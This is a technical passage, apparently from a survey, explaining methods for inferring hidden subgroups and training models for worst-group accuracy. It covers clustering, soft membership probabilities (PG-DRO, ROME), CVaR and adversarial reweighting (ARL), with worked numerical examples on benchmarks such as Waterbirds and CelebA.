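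On Waterbirds and CelebA, GEORGE reduced the features to a single number that measures how far an example lies on the right or wrong side of the decision boundary. Sohoni and colleagues acknowledge that this comes close to selecting the reference model's mistakes. So on these two datasets, the method is closer to Just Train Twice than its description suggests.

The last row of the table uses features from BiT, a network pretrained on a very large image collection, instead of the reference model's. With the resulting clusters, worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 53.7% to 87.3%, close to the 89.3% that group DRO reached with true labels. However, BiT features did worse on the other datasets, and on U-MNIST their clusters never isolated the 8s. Selecting features by silhouette score, which favors compact clusters, would also have ruled out BiT on CelebA, where it scored lower than the features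 that performed worse.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, use a simpler rule and work out exactly when it succeeds. They compute the average feature vector of each class, then move an example into the minority group if it lies closer to the other class's average than to its own. Their analysis assumes two equally common classes, a core feature of strength 1 and a spurious feature of strength B that agrees with the label in a share ρ of examples. The rule separates majority from minority perfectly if

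(2ρ − 1) · B² > 1

With ρ = 0.95, B has to exceed 1.05, so the background needs to be only slightly stronger than the bird. With ρ = 0.75, B has to exceed 1.41. Below the threshold, every example is closest to its own class's average, so the rule finds no minority.

### Clustering explanation heatmaps

A network's features also contain information that doesn't affect its prediction, and clusters may form around that information. *ExMap* (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, 2024) therefore clusters heatmaps that show which pixels the prediction depended on. The method starts with the network's output and works backwards through the layers, dividing each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, until every pixel has a score. An image that the network classified by its lake should then have a different heatmap from one it classified by its bird.

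ExMap clusters the heatmaps of all validation images together and crosses the clusters with the class labels to get groups. It then refits the last layer of the network on these groups, as deep feature reweighting does with true group labels. A standard rule based on the eigenvalues of a similarity matrix sets the number of clusters. Replacing the clustering algorithm with k-means, a simpler method, barely changed worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

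ExMap reached 92.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 76.2% for the original GEORGE, but most of this gain comes from last-layer retraining rather than from heatmaps. When Chakraborty and colleagues combined GEORGE's feature clusters with the same retraining, they got 91.7%. On CelebA, the original GEORGE reached 53.7%, GEORGE with this retraining reached 83.3%, and ExMap reached 84.4%.

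Heatmaps helped more on UrbanCars, a dataset in which the background and an object beside the car are both spurious features. When both were unusual for the type of car, accuracy was 69 points below the average under ERM, 63 with feature clusters and 31 with heatmap clusters. The network also relied slightly more on the object with feature clusters than under ERM.

### A tree of easy and hard examples

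Most methods discard the groups once the final model is trained. Garg and colleagues keep them as part of the model, which they call a neural classification tree. They build it in rounds:

1. Start with one node per class and train the network briefly, for a single epoch on Waterbirds.
2. Send each correctly classified example to an "easy" branch of its node and each misclassified one to a "hard" branch. Two classes now have four nodes.
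3. Train the network to predict an example's node, using weights or resampling to stop the large nodes from dominating.
4. Split the nodes again in the same way. An example now counts as correct only if the network picks its exact node, so a hard landbird that the network takes for an easy landbird is an error.

A hard node with fewer than 20 training examples merges back into its easy sibling, and a stopping rule sets the depth without using group labels. Every final node scores a new image, and the node with the highest score gives both the class and the branch, so a user can see which kind of example the model matched the image to.

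The table shows where images from known groups ended up after the first split, as percentages averaged over five runs. ISIC is a collection of skin-lesion photographs in which many benign lesions, but few malignant ones, have a coloured patch beside them. The coloured digits have five classes, each with its own usual colour.

| Group | In the hard branch of its class | Comparison group | In the easy branch of its class |
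|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on water | 82 | Landbirds on land | 92 |
| Waterbirds on land | 74 | Waterbirds on water | 90 |
| Blond men | 73 | Blond women | 74 |
| Benign lesions without a patch | 47 | Benign lesions with a patch | 99.7 |
| Digit 8 | 71 | Other digits from 5 to 9 | 86 |
| Digits in an unusual colour | 84 | Digits in the usual colour | 99 |

These capture rates measure recall, and a branch with high recall may still consist mostly of examples from other groups. After a second split, one of the hard nodes for blond hair held 60% of blond men and 14% of blond women. At those rates, that node would hold about 840 blond men and 3,200 blond women from the CelebA training set.

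Group sizes probably explain the low figure for benign lesions without a patch. This is the largest group, with 9,861 training images, compared with 7,420 of benign lesions with a patch and 1,843 of malignant lesions. Even among lesions without a patch, benign ones outnumber malignant ones by at least five to one. A model can therefore classify most images in this group correctly without learning much about lesions, and correctly classified images go to the easy branch.

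GEORGE separated the same two groups almost perfectly, because patches are easy to distinguish in a network's features whether or not they cause errors. When Sohoni and colleagues combined the clusters without patches, precision was above 99% and recall above 97%. In 70% of runs, one of those clusters consisted mostly of lesions that had needed a biopsy, a harder group that the researchers had not labelled in advance. Training on the clusters did not improve results for either group, nor did training with the true patch labels. Sohoni and colleagues suspect that these lesions are inherently hard to classify.

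Garg and colleagues also argue theoretically for separate branches. In their example, the background is a signal twice as strong as the bird. A single linear classifier has a worst-group error of at least 15.9%, which it reaches by giving the background no weight. Two specialists, one for each kind of example, each have an error of 1.3%, because one uses water as evidence of a waterbird and the other uses it as evidence of a landbird.

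That comparison assumes that each image reaches the right specialist. But anyone who sees the background and knows that it disagrees with the class can infer the class. If the model has to infer the group, no arrangement of branches can beat 15.9% in this example, because the background carries no information about the bird when both groups count equally. The tree's good results on real data need another explanation, perhaps the extra weight it gives to small nodes.

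### Too few groups or too many

With too few clusters, a small group shares its cluster with many easier examples, and their low losses hide its high loss. Adding clusters leaves fewer examples in each, eventually too few for a reliable estimate. If a model's true accuracy on a group is 80%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 1.8 points with 500 examples and 8.9 points with 20. Group DRO concentrates on whichever group measures worst, and among a hundred small clusters, that is often due to sampling noise.

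Sohoni and colleagues saw both effects on U-MNIST when they fixed the number of clusters per class:

| Clusters per class | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 95.0 |
| 5 | 96.3 |
| 10 | 95.9 |
| 25 | 94.4 |
| 100 | 90.8 |

ERM, which uses no groups, reached 93.9%, so it did better than training with 100 clusters. Between 2 and 25 clusters, however, the exact number mattered little. The tree's second split, which doubles the number of possible groups, also lowered worst-group accuracy on CelebA, from 86.1% to 82.0%. On Waterbirds, it changed worst-group accuracy by about a point or less.

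Some clustering methods do not require the number of clusters to be set. *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering* (2022) groups examples by the gradients of their losses using DBSCAN, which finds dense regions and leaves out isolated points. DBSCAN still requires a distance threshold and a minimum number of neighbours, but on Waterbirds these choices had fairly little effect on how well it recovered the true groups.

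### Groups unrelated to the cause of the errors

A clustering can be accurate and produce groups of a suitable size, yet still be useless if it follows a feature unrelated to the model's errors. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* by training with many different groupings of the same data. In one of their four datasets, the task is to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. They selected the training images so that the presence or absence of a pacemaker matched the diagnosis for 95% of patients of one sex and 80% of the other. The test data had no such correlation.

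Grouping patients by sex can fail to help even when a model's reliance on pacemakers makes its accuracy differ between men and women. Across the four datasets, grouping by sex or its equivalent gave worse overall results than ERM in 10 of 16 experiments, and random groups were usually harmful too. Grouping by class and the spurious attribute helped, and it also did more for the disadvantaged sex or its equivalent. Averaged over group DRO and equal sampling, accuracy for the worse-off sex was 70.5% with ERM, 69.9% with groups based on class and sex, and 77.9% with groups based on class and pacemaker.

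This is because reweighting changes how often a group appears but not what it contains. In a group of patients of one sex with fluid around the lungs, most have pacemakers, however much weight the group gets. Alloula and colleagues measured how close reweighting by each grouping could bring the training data to the unbiased test data, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence was 0.527 before reweighting and did not change with groups based on class and sex. Groups based on class and pacemaker lowered it to 0.113, and groups based on all three attributes lowered it to zero. These values correlated strongly with the results of training, but a developer could not compute them without knowing the spurious attribute and the test distribution.

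Splitting useful groups further did little harm. When Alloula and colleagues randomly split each group in two, results hardly changed, and finer categories of gender and religion made no significant difference on CivilComments. This fits the U-MNIST figures, where only a large number of clusters did serious damage. If a developer is unsure which attribute matters, using a few too many groups is less risky than using groups that leave that attribute out.

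### How many wrong group labels training tolerates

In the same study, group DRO and equal sampling began to lose accuracy once more than 10% of the group labels were wrong, but still did better than ERM. Zhu and colleagues ran a similar test by replacing randomly chosen group labels with random ones from the same class. Worst-group accuracy stayed high as long as they replaced fewer than 10% of the labels. With two groups per class, about half of the replacements would have been correct by chance, so replacing 10% would have made roughly 5% of the labels wrong.

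Such percentages allow for very impure minority groups. If 10% of the group labels for waterbirds were wrong, 106 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water would join the minority group and about 6 of the 56 waterbirds on land would leave it. Only a third of the resulting group would be waterbirds on land. Clusters and error sets achieve precision in this range, which helps explain why they work as well as they do. With inferred groups, Zhu and colleagues came within 2.5 points of the worst-group accuracy they got from true labels on Waterbirds, and within 0.4 points on CelebA.

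Small amounts of noise in group labels can remove the advantage of having them. *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (2024) found that its method, which uses no group labels, could outperform methods that use them when only 5% of those labels were wrong.

Random mistakes also differ from the ones that group inference makes. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* (2024) examined the CelebA images that its method had put in the wrong group. About 92% were women with short hair grouped as men, and the rest were men with long hair grouped as women. Whether these mistakes do harm depends on what the classifier has learned. If it uses hair length as a sign of gender, a woman with short blond hair may be as hard for it to classify as a blond man, and the same extra weight would help.

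## Soft assignment by estimating membership probabilities

With hard assignment, an image whose background is 51% likely to be land counts as much towards the land group as an image at 99%. Soft assignment keeps these probabilities and uses them as weights.

### The soft group risk

To get a group's loss from the *membership probabilities* P_ig, multiply each example's loss by its probability, add up the results, and divide by the sum of the probabilities:

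R_g = Σ P_ig · ℓ_i / n_g, where n_g = Σ P_ig

Both sums run over all training examples. R_g is the *soft group risk*, and n_g is the *effective group size*, the expected number of members if the probabilities are right. Ten images that each have a 10% chance of belonging to a group add one to its effective size.

If every probability is 0 or 1, n_g is the number of examples in the group and R_g is their average loss, so training for the worst group is ordinary group DRO. If every example has the same chance of belonging to a given group, the probabilities contain no information and each group's risk equals the average loss over the whole dataset, so training for the worst group is equivalent to ERM.

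The group DRO algorithm barely changes. The group weights q_g still grow with the group losses, and the model still takes a gradient step on Σ q_g · R_g. Substituting the soft risk into this sum and collecting the terms that contain ℓ_i gives the weight of example i in the update:

w_i = Σ over g of q_g · P_ig / n_g

These weights sum to one. With hard labels, only the term for the example's own group remains, so its weight is q_g / n_g. With soft labels, an example that may belong to either of two groups gets part of its weight from each.

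### Six examples

The table shows six examples that belong either to group A or to group B. Hard assignment puts an example in B if its probability of belonging to B is above 0.5. The last two columns assume that group DRO has raised B's weight to 0.7 and lowered A's to 0.3.

| Example | Probability of B | Loss | Share of B's loss weights, hard (%) | Share of B's loss weights, soft (%) | Weight in the update, hard (%) | Weight in the update, soft (%) |
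|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 4 | 7.5 | 10.3 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 4 | 7.5 | 10.3 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 9 | 7.5 | 12.6 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 | 17 | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 50 | 26 | 35.0 | 21.5 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 50 | 39 | 35.0 | 28.2 |

Under hard assignment, B consists of the last two examples and its loss is (0.6 + 2.0) / 2 = 1.30. Under soft assignment, B's effective size is 2.3, the sum of the six probabilities. Its loss is (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.40 + 0.36 + 1.80) / 2.3 = 1.14.

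The fourth example has the second-highest loss and a 40% chance of belonging to B, but hard assignment places it in A, where its weight in the update is only 7.5%, less than half of the 16.7% it would have under ERM. Soft assignment raises this weight to 17.0%. Soft assignment also removes the jump in loss at the threshold. If the fourth example's probability rose from 0.49 to 0.51, hard assignment would move it into B and B's loss would drop from 1.30 to 1.20, while the soft loss would stay at 1.13.

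The drawback is that the groups become more alike. The first three examples probably belong to A, but together they carry 17% of the weight in B's soft loss and pull it down. The gap between the two group losses falls from 0.95 with hard assignment (1.30 against 0.35) to 0.77 with soft assignment (1.14 against 0.37), so group DRO shifts weight towards B more slowly.

### When the soft risk equals the true one

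This blurring isn't necessarily an error. Suppose each row of the table stands for 100 examples and the probabilities are accurate. Then 230 examples belong to B, and their average loss is 1.14, the same as the soft risk. The hard group would contain 200 examples, 50 of them from A, and would leave out 80 members of B. Its loss of 1.30 is too high because the members it leaves out are mostly easy.

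This calculation assumes that members and non-members in the same row have the same average loss. Suppose instead that the 40 members of B in the fourth row have a loss of 2.2 and the other 60 examples a loss of 0.2. The row's average is still 1.0, so the soft risk is still 1.14, but B's true loss is now 1.35.

The probabilities must therefore account for everything the loss depends on. Sohoni, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022) prove in *BARACK* that the true membership probabilities given the input and the class label recover every group's true loss. This holds for any model, because a model's loss on an example depends only on that example's input and label.

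Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, had less information: unreliable group labels and a second dataset that showed how often each label was right, but not how this varied with the model's predictions. They trained for the worst set of probabilities consistent with that dataset, much as *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) chooses soft memberships adversarially. In tests on census and credit data, they changed between 10% and 50% of the group labels at random. Models trained as if the labels were correct broke the fairness constraints more as the noise increased. Models trained with soft assignment met the constraints on average at every noise level but made more errors overall.

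Small errors in the probabilities matter most for small groups. BARACK's analysis assumes that the estimated probabilities for each example are off by at most r in total variation, which is the total probability placed on the wrong groups. The worst-group loss can then exceed the best achievable loss by an amount of order r/q, where q is the smallest group's share of the data, plus a term that shrinks as the dataset grows.

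Waterbirds illustrates why the group's share appears in the denominator. Suppose a classifier assigns a 95% probability of a land background to every waterbird on land and a 5% probability to every waterbird on water. The 56 waterbirds on land then contribute 53 to their group's effective size, and the 1,057 on water contribute another 53. If the losses are 2.0 on land and 0.1 on water, the land group's soft risk is 1.05. Thresholding the same probabilities at 0.5 would classify every background correctly and give the true loss of 2.0. The classifier is badly calibrated, since none of the images with a 5% probability of land show land. Soft assignment helps when the classifier's probabilities reflect real uncertainty, but poor calibration can hide a small group's high loss.

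### PG-DRO

PG-DRO, the method of Ghosal and Li, combines the probabilities from its attribute classifier with the known class labels. If the classifier gives a waterbird image a 70% chance of having a land background, the image gets a probability of 0.7 for waterbirds on land, 0.3 for waterbirds on water, and zero for both landbird groups. PG-DRO then keeps these probabilities fixed while it trains a new model to perform well on the worst group.

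The full objective adds the group-size term from group DRO, with the effective size in place of the number of members:

minimise over θ: the largest value over all groups g of [ (1/n_g) · Σ P_ig · ℓ_i(θ) + C/√n_g ]

The constant C compensates for poorer generalisation on small groups. On Waterbirds, C = 2 gave a worst-group accuracy 5.1 points higher than C = 0. If C is too high, the model underfits the large groups. On CivilComments, the best results came without the term (C = 0).

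Inflated probabilities weaken this correction as well as the group loss. In the Waterbirds example above, they raise the effective size of the smallest group from 56 to 106, which reduces the extra term from 0.27 to 0.19 when C = 2.

Ghosal and Li describe PG-DRO as the first method, to their knowledge, to use group probabilities in place of hard membership. Three years earlier, however, Wang and colleagues had trained models with soft group assignments under fairness constraints. PG-DRO applies soft assignment to the worst-group loss and gives practical ways to get the probabilities.

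One of these needs no labelled examples. CLIP, the network trained to match images with text, can compare each image with a short description of each attribute value, such as "male" and "female" for CelebA. If s_e is the similarity between the image and the description of value e, the probability of e is

exp(s_e / T) divided by the sum of exp(s / T) over all values

The temperature T determines how soft the assignment is. If the similarities to two groups differ by 0.02, the group with the larger one gets a probability of 88% with T = 0.01 but only 55% with T = 0.1. The ranking is the same in both cases, so hard labels would not change, but the soft group risks could change considerably.

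The next table shows how often the most probable background was correct in each Waterbirds group, in per cent.

| Source of probabilities | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, all validation labels | 95.1 | 96.7 | 92.8 | 97.1 |
| Classifier, 5% of validation labels | 89.4 | 94.1 | 96.4 | 90.7 |
| CLIP, no labels | 97.3 | 88.6 | 83.9 | 98.3 |

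CLIP would identify waterbirds on land, the smallest group, more precisely than the classifier trained on 5% of the labels, though it would miss more of them. If these rates hold on the training images, the classifier would find 54 of the 56 members but also add about 98 waterbirds on water, so 36% of its group would be correct. CLIP would find 47 members and add 18 other images, so 72% of its group would be correct.

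Despite this difference, the two sources led to almost the same worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, 89.2% with the small labelled set and 89.4% with CLIP, compared with 91.0% with all validation labels. On CelebA the three figures were 89.4%, 88.8% and 90.0%. PG-DRO did at least as well as hard labels from the same source in every comparison Ghosal and Li ran. On Waterbirds, CLIP took 0.2 hours, while a semi-supervised attribute classifier took 7.3. Ghosal and Li list the CLIP version as using no group labels, but this applies most clearly to training, because their general procedure selects models by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires group labels.

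PG-DRO uses the class label to rule out groups, but not to adjust the probabilities of those that remain. Consider an image whose background looks equally like land and water. Since 95% of waterbirds in the training data are on water, the chance of land should be about 5% if the bird is a waterbird and 95% if it is a landbird. CLIP doesn't have access to these shares, so it would assign 50% in both cases. A trained classifier could learn them, but PG-DRO samples its labelled examples according to how frequent they are, presumably to balance the groups, which would remove the difference in shares. If 105 waterbirds had such backgrounds, about 5 would be on land, but probabilities of 50% would add more than 52 to the effective size of the group of waterbirds on land.

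The class label matters even for hard group predictions. When the BARACK researchers withheld it from their group classifier, the final model's worst-group accuracy fell on all four datasets, often by 10 points or more. Part of that drop is specific to their design, because without the label their classifier must identify the class as well as the attribute. PG-DRO avoids that part of the drop by ruling out the groups of other classes.

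### ROME-EM

PG-DRO learns the groups before it trains the final model, whereas ROME (robust mixture ensemble) learns groups and predictors together. Li, Liu and colleagues designed ROME to predict continuous outcomes, such as income, from tabular data, with squared error as the loss (*Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity*, 2025).

Sensitive attributes such as age, sex and race help determine each person's group, so nobody has to choose the relevant combinations of attributes in advance. Developers can keep these attributes out of the models that predict the outcome, where law or policy may restrict their use.

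The linear version, ROME-EM, assumes that each group has its own linear relationship between features and outcome. It uses expectation maximisation (EM), a standard method for fitting models with unobserved groups:

1. Start with a rough hard assignment, either random or from clustering the sensitive attributes. Fit a linear regression to each group, and a logistic regression that predicts the group from the attributes.
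2. In the E-step, update every person's membership probabilities, using both the attributes and how well each group's regression predicts that person's outcome.
3. In the M-step, refit all the regressions, weighting each person by these probabilities.
4. Repeat the E-step and M-step until the parameters barely change.

The E-step is an application of Bayes' rule. If π_ig is the probability of group g from the attributes alone, and e_ig is the error of that group's regression on person i, then

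P_ig = π_ig · exp(−e_ig² / 2) divided by the sum of the same expression over all groups

Suppose someone's attributes suggest group 1 with a probability of 70% and group 2 with 30%. Group 1's regression misses the outcome by 2.0, and group 2's by 0.5. Multiplying each probability by a measure of that model's fit gives 0.7 × 0.135 = 0.095 and 0.3 × 0.882 = 0.265, so the probabilities become 26% and 74%. The update depends on which group's model fits the person better, unlike in an error set, where a high loss under one model marks the person as part of a minority.

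In the M-step, each group's new regression minimises its soft group risk. ROME-EM moves only halfway from the old parameters to the new ones, and takes smaller steps if the half step does not improve the fit.

The final stage combines the group regressions into a single predictor by giving each a fixed weight that doesn't depend on a new person's membership probabilities. ROME-EM chooses the weights to maximise the explained variance under the worst mixture of groups, where explained variance is the reduction in squared error compared with predicting zero. These are the weights that minimise the average squared prediction, subject to a constraint on how far they can move from an equal split.

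Improving this criterion can increase worst-group squared error. Suppose the outcome is 3x in one group and x in the other, where x has mean zero and variance one. Equal weights give the prediction 2x and a squared error of 1 in both groups. Without the constraint, ROME-EM would predict x, which raises the worst-group explained variance from 0 to 1 but also raises the worst-group squared error from 1 to 4. The setting of the constraint can therefore have a large effect on worst-group error.

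Li and colleagues tested ROME-EM on simulated data from four groups, with 8,000 people and 20 features in each of 100 runs. It recovered the groups' true coefficients well, unlike a single regression on the pooled data. Average worst-group squared error was about 11% lower with ROME-EM (32.59) than with the pooled regression (36.56).

That figure is for the best of 27 settings of the constraint, and the pooled regression had no comparable setting to tune. The remaining error is also very large, given that the noise in the outcomes had a variance of only 0.01. Almost all of it comes from using one linear predictor for groups whose coefficients often have opposite signs. Adding up the squares of the published coefficients suggests that predicting zero for everyone would give the worst group an error of about 33, though this is a rough estimate that ignores how the attributes differ between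 groups. Still, it suggests that ROME-EM found the groups but lost most of the benefit for the worst one when it combined their models.

On three real datasets, ROME-EM sometimes failed to converge and sometimes gave all the groups similar parameters, which made it almost the same as a pooled regression. Li and colleagues attribute this to weak group structure, uninformative starting points and the restrictive assumptions of the linear model. The simulation had a more informative starting point. They describe its initial assignment as deliberately wrong because they moved half of the people to incorrect groups, but that left the other half in the right group, compared with only a quarter under random assignment to four groups.

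Collapse can also sustain itself. If all the regressions make the same errors, the E-step can distinguish the groups only by the sensitive attributes. If these don't separate the groups either, everyone gets the same membership probabilities, and the M-step fits the pooled regression again.

The scale of the outcome may contribute. The E-step formula assumes that errors have a variance of one, so errors much smaller than one hardly affect the probabilities. On a real dataset of crime rates, the neural models had an average squared error of about 0.02, which makes exp(−e²/2) about 0.99. If ROME-EM used the same scale, even clearly different regressions would have given almost identical evidence about group membership.

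### ROME-MoE

The neural version replaces the linear regressions with a *mixture of experts*. It has between two and four small networks, called experts, each of which predicts the outcome from the non-sensitive features. Another network, the gate, takes the sensitive attributes and outputs a set of weights that sum to one. These weights serve as the person's membership probabilities. In one variant, the gate also takes the non-sensitive features. The prediction is the average of the experts' outputs, weighted by the gate, and all the networks train together on the loss

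(1 − α) × average loss + α × worst group loss

The average loss covers everyone in the current batch, and α sets how much extra weight the worst group gets. Li and colleagues use α = 0.05 in their main experiments, which makes the extra emphasis mild. In a batch of 64 people where the worst group has 10 members assigned with certainty, each of those 10 gets about a third more weight than the others. Group DRO, by contrast, can put nearly all the weight on one group.

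ROME-MoE's group loss differs from the soft group risk. For each group, the algorithm adds up the weighted squared errors of the people whose membership weight is above 0.1, then divides by the number of those people. The soft risk would divide by the sum of their weights. In the six-example table, four examples have a probability above 0.1 of belonging to B, and their weighted losses add up to 2.6. ROME-MoE's formula would therefore give B a loss of 0.65, compared with a soft risk of 1.14.

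Dividing by the number of people also gives the gate an incentive to split people between groups, because this can lower the loss without improving any predictions. Suppose there are two groups, everyone has a squared error of 1, and the two experts make the same predictions. If each person belongs entirely to one group, both group losses are 1. If the gate gives everyone weights of 0.5 and 0.5, both losses fall to 0.5. PG-DRO cannot lower its loss in this way because its probabilities are fixed before the final model trains, but ROME-MoE's gate learns from the same loss as the experts. The small value of α limits the incentive, and dividing by the sum of the weights would remove it in this example.

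ROME-MoE was more dependable than ROME-EM on the real datasets, and it had lower worst-group squared error than other methods that kept sensitive attributes out of the outcome model. But those attributes still affect its predictions through the gate, so two people with identical non-sensitive features can get different predictions if they differ in age, sex or race. The gate also needs these attributes for every new person, so an organisation that can collect them only during development could not use ROME-MoE as designed.

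## Soft assignment by searching for the groups with the highest loss

PG-DRO and ROME try to estimate which group each example really belongs to. Other methods search instead for the memberships that make the current model look worst, and train the model against those. Researchers describe this as a game between the model and an opponent. The opponent is simply a second optimisation, which raises the loss that training lowers:

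minimise over θ, maximise over the allowed memberships P: the largest soft group risk R_g

The search can run without any group labels. If the true memberships are among those allowed, the highest loss the search finds is at least as high as the true worst-group loss. Training to reduce that loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the true worst-group loss. How useful the bound is depends on which memberships are allowed.

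### An opponent with no restrictions

The six examples from the previous section have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 and 2.0. An opponent that can form any group will put the last example in a group of its own, with a loss of 2.0. Training would then lower only the single highest loss in the data.

The usual remedy is a minimum group size. If a group must contain at least a third of the data, the opponent needs two of the six examples. It takes those with losses of 1.0 and 2.0, and the worst group has a loss of 1.5. Swapping either one for another example would lower the average, and so would adding a third. The opponent's best move is always to sort the examples by loss and take the top fraction α, where α is the minimum share. The average loss of that fraction is the *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR:

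CVaR = maximum over P of Σ P_i · ℓ_i / (αn), with every P_i between 0 and 1 and Σ P_i = αn

The formula allows soft memberships, but almost all of them end up at 0 or 1. With α = 0.4, the group needs an effective size of 2.4. The two highest-loss examples belong to it fully, the next one has a membership of 0.4, and the group's average loss is (2.0 + 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 2.4 = 1.35.

CVaR also has a form that involves no groups:

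CVaR = minimum over t of [ t + (1/α) · average of max(ℓ_i − t, 0) ]

At α = 1/3 and t = 0.6, two losses exceed the threshold, by 0.4 and 1.4. The excess averaged over all six examples is 0.3, and 0.6 + 3 × 0.3 gives 1.5 again. Training can adjust t and the model together. Examples with losses below t contribute nothing to the model's gradient.

This objective is appealing because it covers so many possible groups. Six examples can form 57 different groups with at least two members, and none has a loss above 1.5. A developer doesn't need to know what defines the hidden groups or how many there are, only a lower bound on the size of the smallest.

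*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) proves a similar guarantee with a different limit on the opponent. CVaR caps each example's weight at 1/α times its ordinary weight. The paper instead limits the chi-square divergence, which is the average squared relative change in the weights. The loss of a minority group with share α is then at most the worst-case loss within a divergence of (1/α − 1)². For a share of one third, this limit is 4, and the worst case over the six examples is 1.91, a looser ceiling than 1.5.

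The assumed minimum group share can also be correct at first and become wrong later. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated a service whose users leave more often when the model makes mistakes on them. Two equally large groups started with similar, high accuracy. One group then lost a few users by chance, retraining with ERM favoured the other group, and after 500 rounds hardly any data came from the smaller one.

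CVaR is also too pessimistic because it covers every set of a given size, and the worst such set is rarely a group anyone would recognise. Suppose that in every real group, 10% of the examples have a loss of 2.0 and the rest have 0.1. Every group then has the same average loss, 0.29, but CVaR with α = 5% is 2.0. Hashimoto and colleagues note that their bound is tighter when losses vary much more between groups than within them, and the same is true of CVaR. Training also suffers because 95% of the data has no effect on the gradient at any step.

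CVaR also picks up mislabelled examples, as error sets do. If the example with a loss of 2.0 is mislabelled, it accounts for two thirds of the worst group's loss.

### Fixing the group sizes when some labels are known

Group labels for part of the data can narrow the opponent's choices. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* uses them in a method called worst-off DRO, which keeps labelled examples in their known groups. The opponent chooses soft memberships for the rest, but each group's total share must stay within a tolerance ε of the share estimated from the labelled examples.

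In a small case with no labels, three examples have losses of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.2, and the two groups must hold 60% and 40% of the data. Their effective sizes are therefore 1.8 and 1.2. If group 1 has the higher group weight relative to its size, the opponent fills it from the top:

| Loss | Membership of group 1 | Membership of group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1.0 |

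Group 1 has a loss of (2.0 + 0.8) / 1.8 = 1.56 and group 2 has a loss of 0.33. The assignment still sorts examples by loss, but every example now belongs to a group, so none drops out of training as some would under CVaR.

Without the size constraint, this opponent would put all three examples in group 1, whereas the free opponent described earlier chose the smallest group it could. They differ because this method divides each group's total loss by its expected size, 1.8, instead of its actual size, to keep the search easy to solve. Adding an example can then only increase the result. With all three in group 1, the formula gives 3.2 / 1.8 = 1.78, although the true average loss is 1.07.

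For each batch, the method solves for the worst memberships, updates the model by gradient descent and updates the group weights as in group DRO. Because the solver works on one batch at a time, the group shares have to hold within each batch. A batch of 128 Waterbirds images contains 1.5 waterbirds on land on average, but a random batch may well contain none or four, so a tolerance of zero would often rule out the true memberships.

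The guarantee needs a wide margin of error. In the Waterbirds experiments, 508 images had group labels, and only five showed waterbirds on land. The paper's general bound allows a 16% chance that a share estimated from 508 images is off by more than five percentage points, over four times the true 1.2% share of waterbirds on land. The actual error would usually be far smaller, but an estimate based on five images is still rough.

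The table gives percentage accuracy on the minority group when about a tenth of the training data is labelled. The digits are coloured, and the census task is to predict income. "Loss threshold" is Hashimoto and colleagues' approach, which uses no group labels in training.

| Method | Waterbirds | Digits | Census | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 60 | 13 | 68 | 45 |
| Loss threshold | 65 | 10 | 68 | 39 |
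| Group DRO, labelled examples only | 44 | 36 | 67 | 40 |
| Worst-off DRO | 65 | 39 | 71 | 49 |
| Group DRO, all labels | 83 | 50 | 82 | 80 |

Compared with the loss threshold, knowing the group sizes helped a lot on the digits and CelebA, a little on the census data and not at all on Waterbirds. Full labels added another 11 to 31 points. The size constraint evidently rules out many bad assignments but still allows many that look nothing like the true groups.

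Groups often correspond to race, sex or age, and the researchers did not want to infer attributes that people may have chosen to withhold. They therefore avoided PG-DRO's approach of predicting the missing labels. A worst-case membership doesn't estimate a person's real group, because the opponent would assign anyone with a high loss to the minority, whatever their background.

### Opponents that can pick out only simple groups

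Another method lets the opponent choose groups of any size, as long as a simple rule describes them. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, call such groups computationally identifiable, meaning some function in a chosen family can pick out the members from their inputs and class labels.

One example uses points of two colours on a plane. A classifier that is not given the colours makes most of its mistakes on green points, which lie lower down. The rule "positive examples near the bottom" describes those mistakes well without using colour. Mistakes caused by random outliers would be scattered over the plane, and no simple rule would identify them.

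Their method, ARL, trains two networks in alternation. One does the task. The other takes an example's input and class label and outputs a number f_i between 0 and 1. Rescaling these numbers gives the training weights:

λ_i = 1 + n · f_i / Σ f

The weights can look arbitrary, but putting them into the average loss and separating the two terms gives a familiar result:

(1/n) · Σ λ_i · ℓ_i = (1/n) · Σ ℓ_i + Σ f_i · ℓ_i / Σ f

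The first term is the ERM objective. The second is the soft group risk of a single group whose membership probabilities are the f_i. ARL therefore trains on both the average loss and the loss of one adversarial group, and every example keeps at least half the weight it would have under ERM. In the experiments, the weights clustered near 1 and 4. The formula gives those values when f_i is 1 for a third of the examples and 0 for the rest.

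The formula sets no minimum group size, so only the simplicity of the function stops the opponent from singling out one example. Lahoti and colleagues warn that a more flexible function may overfit to outliers, and a linear one worked best on their small datasets about income, law school admission and reoffending. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. ARL raised AUC for the worst-off group on all three datasets and raised overall AUC on two.

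ARL still did worse when class labels were noisy. A likely reason is that the opponent's input includes the label. Even a linear function can express a rule such as "labelled positive, but with inputs typical of a negative", which describes mislabelled examples fairly well.

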